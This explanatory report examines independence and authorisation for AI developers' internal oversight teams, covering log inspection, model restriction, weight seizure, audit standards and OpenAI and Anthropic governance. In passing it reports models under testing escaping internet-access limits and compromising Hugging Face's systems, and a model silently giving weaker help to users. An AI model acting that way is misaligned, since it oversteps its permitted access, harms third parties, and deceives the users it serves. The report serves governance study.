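# Independence and authorisation requirements for internal oversight of deployed AI systems

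## What internal oversight of a deployed AI system can do, and to whom

Internal oversight of an AI system is the checking that a developer's own employees do on a system already in use, along with any power they have to limit it or switch it off. These employees make up the developer's oversight function. They check the work of the product line, meaning the teams and managers who build the system, ship it and earn revenue from it. A system counts as deployed even if only the developer's own staff use it. Staff often face fewer restrictions than customers. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface with limited permissions, whereas employees can rewrite a model's instructions, change the tools it can use, and set up systems that call on other systems with little human supervision.

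On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord publicly promising such checking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which all of them report. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams by December 31. Forming the teams leaves open whether their members answer to the managers whose product they are checking, and whose permission they need, and in what form, before they open a customer's conversation or turn a model off.

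### The parts of a deployed system

A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, so developers guard them closely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists the protections for its unreleased weights: encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed access logs, and a requirement that more than one person approve access. Security and infrastructure engineers therefore tend to control the weights day to day.

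The serving software loads the weights onto computers, passes each request to the model and sends back the answer. It also holds the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins) and connects the model to outside tools. The product line usually runs this software, though not always on its own machines. Anthropic, for example, also sells access to its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so a change to the service can involve another company's engineers.

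Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that scan a conversation as it happens and block the reply when a request or an answer looks dangerous. They are separate from the model's weights, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. It set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger even on requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. When a newer classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

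The separation also has a drawback, since a thief who copied the weights would leave the classifiers behind. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) treats the security of weights as a matter for the systems around the model, because controls on the model's behaviour do not prevent theft.

Control of the classifiers can be both an oversight and a product function. At Anthropic they belong to a Safeguards team. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the team as a mix of specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence, engineers, data scientists and product staff.

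Logs are stored records of what users and the system sent each other and what the system did. Developers keep them partly because some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and only someone who can see the requests together will notice. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days.

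The developer does not always hold the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that lets a business keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still analyses the traffic, but warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. While Anthropic phases its scheme in, some eligible customers may use certain of these models with no retention at all, which leaves no stored conversations to open. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

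A customer account links a person or organisation to the system and determines what they may do with it. The developer can warn an account holder, remove a feature or close the account. Within a business account, the customer's own administrators control some settings, including how long the developer retains data.

### Inspection, restriction and seizure

Oversight staff can do three kinds of thing to a deployed AI system. The first is inspection, in which a person or a program examines logs, the model's behaviour or internal records. For example, a reviewer might open a conversation that software has flagged. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read retained conversations from its covered models. When software flags a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic records each opening in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. For its consumer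 products, Anthropic limits review for policy enforcement to designated trust and safety staff with a need to know.

Inspection doesn't change how the system runs, but it reduces the confidentiality of people's conversations, and they may never find out. A program that scans every conversation and a colleague who reads one are both inspecting, but few users would consider them equally intrusive.

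Restriction is any limit on a deployed system, from blocking one account to withdrawing a model. Much of it is routine. For example, if a classifier flags a possible attempt to write spam, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the model's answer. For repeated or severe violations, it can warn the user or close the account.

Withdrawing a model is the same kind of act on a far larger scale. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The order came from the government rather than an internal oversight team, but the episode shows that a company can restrict access only as precisely as its controls allow.

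Seizure means taking logs or weights out of the control of those who normally hold them, and it includes copying, freezing or preserving them. In a routine case, a company keeps a conversation that was due for automatic deletion after 30 days because a safety investigation has begun. This counts as seizure because the ordinary deletion schedule no longer applies to that record. Seizing weights would be more drastic. Investigators might, for instance, move a suspect model to storage that the product line's servers cannot reach. Taking custody of the weights can also cut off internal use, whereas withdrawing a model from customers leaves the weights available to any employee who already had access.

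When a company seizes its own model weights, it changes who inside the company can run, copy or delete them. The product line's teams can no longer serve the model or work on it, which is close enough to a loss to justify the word "seizure". The word is still odd for something a company does to its own property. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the court defined a seizure of property as a "meaningful interference" with somebody's possessory interests, roughly their right to hold and use a thing, and a company that owns its weights cannot interfere with its own possession of them.

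Logs are different because they hold other people's data. A lawyer's prompts may contain privileged papers, and a drug company's may contain safety reports about patients who have never used the system and do not know their details were entered into it. If a business keeps the logs in its own cloud under its own encryption keys, a developer that took them without consent would be interfering with that business's possession of them, which would be a seizure in the ordinary sense of the word.

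### The people affected

Users have the most obvious stake. They may lose privacy through an inspection or a service through a restriction, and sometimes they cannot tell that anything has happened. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would detect requests aimed at developing leading AI models and give less effective help without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, in a statement to WIRED quoted by Willison (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the whole category of refusals removed. Users can therefore object to a restriction itself as well as to having no way of knowing about it.

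Business customers have built their own products and routines on the system, so withdrawing it affects people who have never dealt with the developer. After the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to examine how far they had integrated AI models into their tools and what they would need to keep operating. Business customers must also keep their own clients' information confidential. Many of those that Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, wanted any human review of flagged conversations to be done by their own employees, who were already trained and cleared to see such material.

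Oversight affects the product line differently. It loses revenue when a model goes offline, and goodwill when a classifier blocks legitimate work. In response to the June episode, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Safeguards also require staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity protections by moving staff from various teams. None of this makes the product line's objections illegitimate. A manager who says a restriction is needlessly broad may be right, but their bonus may also depend on the decision.

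Oversight also affects members of the public whom the system puts at risk, including people who don't use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI models under internal testing got round limits on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Non-users have no account to close and may have no contract with the developer under which to complain. They benefit from quick, thorough oversight, while the users whose conversations staff must open have reason to want it slow and narrow. A rule about who may inspect, restrict or seize therefore has to divide risk between groups, some of which will have no say in drafting it.

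### Who decides, and what must be on record

Oversight staff are independent to the extent that the people whose work they check cannot direct them, set their pay incentives or dismiss them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the purpose of independence in high-risk industries generally as separating those who assess a risk from those who make the decision, so that commercial pressure does not override safety.

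Authorisation is a recorded decision to allow a specific act, made beforehand by a person entitled to make it. For example, it might allow a reviewer to read particular logs for a stated reason until a set date. An oversight team can have either authorisation or independence without the other.

*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) illustrates authorisation without independence. Early on May 1, 1981, a Federal Express supervisor at Minneapolis–St Paul Airport asked the office manager to look at a package that a forklift had torn. They opened it under a written company policy on insurance claims, cut into a tube inside, saw bags of white powder and called federal drug agents, who identified the powder as cocaine. The policy existed before the package was opened, but the people who ran the office also applied it, and nobody separate from them judged whether it covered this case. An affidavit filed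 after the trial suggested that an employee might have opened the package out of suspicion, not because of the damage. The US Supreme Court left that point unresolved because it made no difference to the constitutional question, but it would matter a good deal to a company checking whether its staff followed the policy.

If Federal Express had instead sent an auditor from headquarters who reported to the board and could open any parcel in the building without asking, the auditor would have been independent of the office, but there might be no record of why one parcel was opened and another left alone. Internal audit, the established corporate function that checks a company's own controls, comes close to this arrangement. Gomez and colleagues describe a unit that reports to the board, is separate from product and safety teams, and by design has unrestricted access to internal information.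 The board approves an audit plan, but the plan lists processes and systems to review, which does not amount to permission to read a particular customer's conversation. Gomez and colleagues also discuss limiting access to sensitive material, for example through tiers and time limits, so a developer could start from unrestricted access and narrow it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which governs searches, seizures and warrants, restrains the government. The US Supreme Court called it "wholly inapplicable" to a private search, even an unreasonable one, unless the searcher acts as the government's agent or with an official's participation or knowledge. The sender of the parcel searched by Federal Express therefore had no constitutional complaint against the company. An AI developer that reads its logs for its own purposes is in the same position as Federal Express. Privacy statutes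 and its contracts with customers may limit what it does, but it doesn't need a warrant, which is a judge's written order allowing officials to search a named place for named things.

Comparing internal oversight with legal searches is useful because courts have long worked on how to let people search without also letting them decide, alone and afterwards, what the search was for. A developer can ignore that experience, or it can consider each protection in turn and ask whether it would be worth copying inside a company, where the person giving permission may work in the same office as the person asking for it, and where a delay may leave a dangerous system running.

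## What independence from the product line means, and the case for and against it

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for internal auditors, sets detailed rules for keeping them independent in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The Standards are a professional code rather than a law, and they apply to organisations of every kind. They are useful for thinking about AI oversight because an outsider could check most of their conditions, such as who approves the audit team's budget.

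The IIA distinguishes objectivity, which means weighing the evidence without bias, from independence, which means that nothing about the auditor's position in the company interferes with an unbiased review. A reviewer can have one without the other. An engineer on the product team may be scrupulously fair about the product's faults, and an auditor who answers only to the board may be a close friend of the head of product. Because a company can't inspect anyone's attitude, its rules have to deal mostly with position.

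### The parts of independence

The IIA wants the head of internal audit to answer directly to the board for the team's work, and recommends reporting to the chief executive on day-to-day administration. Reporting to a lower executive can create a conflict of interest. In the IIA's example, an audit head reports to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury, which that officer runs. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a head of oversight who reports to the executive in charge of selling the model.

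A reporting line does little to protect independence if the people under scrutiny can fire the person doing the reporting. Under the standards, the board therefore authorises the appointment and removal of the audit head, although senior managers may give their views, and it also approves the budget. The IIA treats a budget cut as a threat to independence if it leaves the team unable to do the work in its charter. An AI developer could weaken an oversight team in the same way by withholding computing power or engineers.

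Pay can also undermine independence. The IIA warns against tying an auditor's pay to revenue growth in the activity under review, or basing it mainly on what that activity's managers think of the auditor. It also warns against rewarding auditors for the number of faults they find, which would give them a reason to find more. At AI developers, oversight staff who own shares in the company gain financially when the product sells, even if their bonuses are not linked to sales. The IIA lists investments among the ties that may create a conflict of interest, but a start-up that pays everyone partly in shares would struggle to avoid this conflict.

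Oversight staff also need to see records without first asking the people they are checking. The IIA's *Internal Audit Charter for [name of organization]*, a template for the document that sets out an audit team's powers, gives auditors "full and unrestricted access to all functions, data, records, information, physical property, and personnel". Access must be pertinent to their duties, and they must keep what they learn confidential, but the auditors choose the subjects and decide the scope of each review.

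The charter is a kind of authorisation, since the board approves it in writing and the board's chair and the chief executive both sign it. It authorises standing access, which is advance permission to access a whole class of records without a separate decision on each one.

Auditors should not check their own past work either. The IIA presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired for any activity the auditor was responsible for in the previous 12 months. This rule is hard to apply in AI because the people who understand a safeguard well enough to audit it may have recently built it. Gomez and colleagues warn that recruiting auditors from technical or safety teams can compromise independence unless the company imposes a cooling-off period.

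At least once a year, the audit head must tell the board whether the team is still independent and report any interference, such as managers withholding records or pressing auditors to change their findings. The code lets a board drop some of these conditions if the audit head agrees and records the reasons and what will replace them.

### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model describes where an independent oversight team sits among everyone else who manages risk in a company. It dates from around 2000 and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA (2020) published the current version, dropping the older name "Three Lines of Defense", and updated it in September 2024.

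In the three lines of defense model, the first line is everyone who makes and delivers the product, including support staff such as the IT department. They are responsible for managing the risks of their own work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies, where the first line would be the research leads and product managers, up to the executives in charge of research or product development.

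The second line consists of specialists in areas such as risk management, law and compliance. They help the first line, for example by drafting policies or explaining what a regulation requires. They also monitor and challenge its work.

The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two lines manage risk and reports its findings to the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on managers for most of what they know about the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives this gap in the board's knowledge as a main reason for having auditors. After a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report, and might warn that the method behind it is flawed.

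Schuett sees two more uses for internal audit at an AI developer. Auditors could look for safety practices that don't work, such as a set of tests that misses an important capability. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up, an auditor could take the concern to the board without the sensitive details leaving the company.

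The IIA stresses in *The Three Lines Model* that the lines are roles, not departments, so one team can have more than one. Schuett gives the example of a legal department, which belongs to the second line if it only advises, but to the first if it is responsible for making the company comply. By the same reasoning, a safeguards team that runs the classifiers on a deployed model is part of management, so somebody else has to check whether the classifiers work, even if the team is excellent at its job.

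The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, excluding those who had never heard of it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. Schuett, who reports both surveys, found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. For example, a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the sample was small, and the survey measured only perceived risk.

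### Reporting on a product and stopping it

The Institute of Internal Auditors' charter bars auditors from holding operational authority over anything they review. They may not install controls, approve transactions outside their own team or give orders to other teams' employees. An auditor who discovered that a model was dangerous would therefore have no power to switch it off. They would report the problem, and management or the board would decide what to do.

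The IIA argues that nobody can logically be independent of management while also doing management's job. Risk staff who set limits and policies are, in its phrase, "in the kitchen making sausages". Someone who has ordered a model's withdrawal is no longer the right person to judge that decision, because they now have to defend it.

This arrangement works better for slow problems than for fast ones. The IIA itself notes that board members commonly meet only a few times a year, but a deployed model may answer requests every second. An AI developer could let a risk team stop a model and have the auditors examine how the team uses that power. The risk team would need protection of its own, because its decisions would cost the product line the most money.

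Other fields have made internal oversight independent in different ways. US rules (21 CFR 211.22) require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject materials, packaging, labels and finished products. A company can't release a batch until the unit has reviewed and approved its production records. But section 211.22 gives the unit's staff no special protection against dismissal.

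Data protection officers in the European Union have legally protected independence but no veto. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the role's tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. However, the officer's job is only to inform, advise and monitor, so a company can go ahead against the officer's advice.

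After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. To waive a requirement, a manager under pressure to launch would then need agreement from someone whose budget did not depend on launching. NASA adopted a version of this recommendation.

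An AI developer could copy any of these arrangements by internal policy, but it could usually remove a voluntary oversight post the same way. A drug company's managers can't abolish the quality unit in a reorganisation, because the law requires it.

### Do product teams judge their own systems badly?

Advocates of independence argue that people in a product line gain when its system stays in service, so they judge its risks less fairly than people without that stake would. They conclude that oversight should be separate because fairer judgement is worth the drawbacks of separation. A developer could agree that independent people would judge the risks more fairly but reject the claim that this justifies the drawbacks.

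The claim about what people stand to gain looks the best supported. Several developers have promised to pause development or deployment if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. Schuett points out that a pause would be extremely costly, which gives the people involved a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate.

Product teams also lose when a product fails, which should make them careful. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Those mistakes were visible at once and obviously Google's. But the product line may lose far less from a harm that is rare or delayed, or that falls on people who aren't customers.

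Banks face a similar problem because traders and executives receive bonuses before the losses from their risk-taking appear. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) argue in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* that these employees have incentives to take risks that improve short-term results but can occasionally cause enormous losses.

It is harder to establish whether the prospect of gain distorts safety judgements at AI developers. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often run its safety evaluations as well. Because they want to release the model, they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising. This is plausible, but it is an inference from incentives, not a measurement of how often it happens.

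One objection to independence is that an engineer who knows how the system works may judge it better than an impartial outsider, even if the engineer is biased. Experience in other industries gives this objection some support. Schuett collects criticisms of the Three Lines Model, one of which is that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Few people have expertise in both AI and internal audit, so Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

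An oversight team separate from the product line can still ask the people who built a classifier for their test results, have them explain the failures, and then reach its own conclusion. The engineers don't have the final say on whether their work is good enough. The oversight team needs enough skill to notice when an explanation is flawed, and critics of second-line staff doubt that they have it.

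### Does separation survive contact with management?

Moving oversight staff out of the product line helps only if senior managers don't regain control of them by other means. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to exert influence, and calls staying independent an ongoing challenge for every internal audit team.

OpenAI's board had more formal power than any internal auditor. In November 2023 it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, concludes from this that protection at board level is not enough and that teams inside the company need it too.

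According to Caputo, writing in October 2024, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the company's framework did not protect members from removal. The board's check on the chief executive therefore relied on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

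Caputo proposes copying features of independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest on securities it owns rather than money from Congress. For an AI developer, Caputo suggests that the board ratify appointments to safety teams, that members have protection from removal, and that the company set aside money for the teams' work so that their funding doesn't depend on the company's continued growth.

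The money is the most original part because it addresses people's fear of losing their jobs if they stand up to the chief executive. The analogy's weakness is that statutes protect agency heads, whereas a company's board could reverse its own promise. A change of directors, like the one at OpenAI, might be enough to make that happen. Caputo accepts that the scheme would add friction and divert resources from useful products. Caputo also notes that US law has been moving against independent agencies, and still considers outside regulation necessary.

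Another way to guard against capture is to bring in people from outside. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house audit team, a fully outsourced one and a shared arrangement in which a permanent audit head works with external specialists. They rate the risks of each as follows.

| Risk | In-house | Shared | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or doubtful independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Missing expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
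| Exposure of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. They favour keeping an internal audit head who can call on outsiders as needed. The outsiders need not see everything. When the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but requires the reviewer to trust the company about the facts.

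Sharing the work adds coordination problems, since someone must be clearly responsible for each finding. A developer can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, then moved to a shared one, and by 2024 had brought most of the work in-house.

External auditors can be captured too. Gomez and colleagues note that an audit firm has a reason not to upset a client that also buys its consulting or software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company under review.

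Internal checkers can feel under pressure even when they act on a government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work for it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Congressional investigators later obtained the results while examining the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft.

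Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA at Congress's direction reported that the new structure reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. The survey recorded perceptions and had no comparison group, so it can't show how often pressure changed safety decisions. It does suggest that an official duty to the regulator doesn't stop people from worrying about the employer who pays them.

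### Is the improvement worth the cost?

Independent review takes time. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks it is plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods, and that fixing them could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. Schuett thinks such a delay would be in society's interest and possibly the company's.

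That reasoning fits a model that hasn't been released, but once a model is in use, procedural friction can prolong the danger. Requiring an independent team to complete a full review before anyone can restrict a model might be worse than letting a biased product manager shut it off.

Developers can reduce the friction by choosing what to audit. Gomez and colleagues expect reviews of a model's behaviour to disrupt work most, because they can directly hold up a release. Reviews of committees and decision rules disrupt it least, but they can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax had documented policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had failed to fix.

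Product staff may also regard a separate team as an obstacle, leave it out of early discussions and present it with a finished product. Schuett sees signs of a divide between product and safety teams at some AI developers, which makes trust harder to build. The IIA says that independence "does not mean isolation" and wants auditors to work closely with management. That is good advice, but closer contact increases the risk of capture.

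Ellul and Yerramilli studied whether strong internal risk departments make a difference at 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They considered that banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, without giving the managers real power, in which case a risk department that is stronger on paper should have no effect on losses.

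They scored each bank's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009, mostly from its public filings. Four of the score's six components concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. They measured the danger of large losses by the average return on the bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days each year, which was a loss of 4.7% for the average bank.

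Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller losses on their worst days during 2007 and 2008. They also had better returns and a smaller share of bad loans. Across 1995–2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower risk the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks. But the simple correlation was not statistically significant, so this result depends a good deal on how well they controlled for factors such as size.

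Banks that are already cautious might both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers, in which case the officers would not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks that fared worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis later had weaker risk functions than other banks, although they might have been expected to learn from the experience. Statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

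Their index also measures a risk officer's seniority more than independence. It covers the officer's rank and pay, but not whether the executives who took the risks could dismiss the officer. It is therefore better evidence for having senior oversight staff and an active board committee than for any particular reporting line. The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished banks with strong controls from those with weak ones. Likewise, setting up an internal safety team is the easiest part of oversight for an AI developer and does not show that its controls are strong.

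## How independent oversight is at AI developers today

OpenAI and Anthropic each give people outside management some power over their models. But inside both companies, the people who judge a model's risks are either the executives who want to release it or advisers to those executives.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives evidence of a model's dangers. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, the group makes recommendations but can't hold up a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

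OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, would oversee major launches along with the full board. They could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee.

The position of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general published the state's terms for not objecting, which keep the committee within the foundation and bar its chair from the corporation's board. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

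That is a real veto, held by people who do not run the product. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's other directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The veto also does not fix the weakness Caputo saw in 2024, when management chose the advisory group whose evidence the directors relied on.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little about who is responsible for what. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the European Union's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited, overseen by that company's directors. The section names no officer or reporting line. Elsewhere, the framework allows deployment if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI promises to document why it is acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts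 "as available and appropriate". The framework does not identify the person who makes that judgement, and it refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail.

The document is more specific about how it can be changed. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief compliance officer and several others can propose changes. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". It is unclear whether this lets them reject a change.

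Safety staff without a veto can still persuade a company's leaders to halt a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns its researchers raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capabilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's leaders do sometimes listen to safety staff, at least when the concerns are serious enough, but we can't tell from one case whether they would have listened if the launch had mattered more to the company.

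### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, two people make the equivalent decision. Under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, its specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards around them. Colleagues look for gaps in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead.

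Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Requiring outside approval here is sensible, because a company racing its competitors will be tempted to make that argument.

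The officer's duties include approving decisions under the policy, proposing changes to it, interpreting it, checking major contracts against it, making sure the work has enough resources, and receiving reports of breaches. An internal auditor could not do all of this under the IIA's standards, which keep auditors from running what they review.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, who was then chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that he also guides the company's long-term research and, with other senior technical leaders, oversees the development of its foundational models. Other executives run sales and product management,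 but an officer who oversees a model's development and then judges whether it is safe enough to deploy is reviewing work they are partly responsible for.

Kaplan also has a lot of money at stake. He held about 242 million Anthropic shares on September 30, 2026, possibly including some stock options, according to prospectus figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that price his holding is worth nearly $26 billion, and a safety decision that moved the share price by 1% would change its value by about $258 million. The founders have promised 80% of their wealth to charity, which would still leave Kaplan with roughly $5 billion.

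The arrangement has some merit, because a co-founder understands the models, has the standing to argue with the chief executive, and is much harder to remove than a compliance manager. Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study, which measured rank and pay, gives some support to putting senior people in charge of risk. However, Kaplan's security comes from being a founder, and a less eminent successor would have the same duties with much less protection. The scaling policy commits the company to maintaining the post, but it sets no term and does not specify who appoints the officer, who the officer reports to, or on what grounds the company could remove them.

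The policy also leaves much to the chief executive's discretion. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). This discretion means that employees who want a pause usually have to persuade the chief executive.

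### Complaints that bypass the officer

Anthropic has a better process for when an employee thinks the Responsible Scaling Officer is wrong. Staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously or under their own names, and can choose among recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

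Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record what it finds, and protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic promptly sends the board any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and may also tell the public. In early 2026 the company widened the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help people who are worried but don't yet want to accuse anyone.

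The governance section of the scaling policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision with the officer. The protection covers only breaches of the policy, so a researcher who thinks Anthropic followed every step and still reached a reckless conclusion has no breach to report. However, the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

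About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### The trust above Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to be the most independent part of Anthropic's structure. Its trustees are financially disinterested, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the trust's single share carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds. The trust also chooses its own new members. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was becoming a trustee, it said the trust had appointed him.

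Version 3.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gave the trust a larger role in safety. The trust can now require Anthropic to obtain an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. It also approves the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly.

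Unless the trust requests an outside review, one is required only if a report covers a model capable enough to transform AI research and Anthropic has withheld information that a reader would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written before the trust gained these powers, welcomed the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still relied largely on the company's reporting about itself. The trust can now address this by requesting an outside review whenever it chooses, but the policy does not require it to ever request one.

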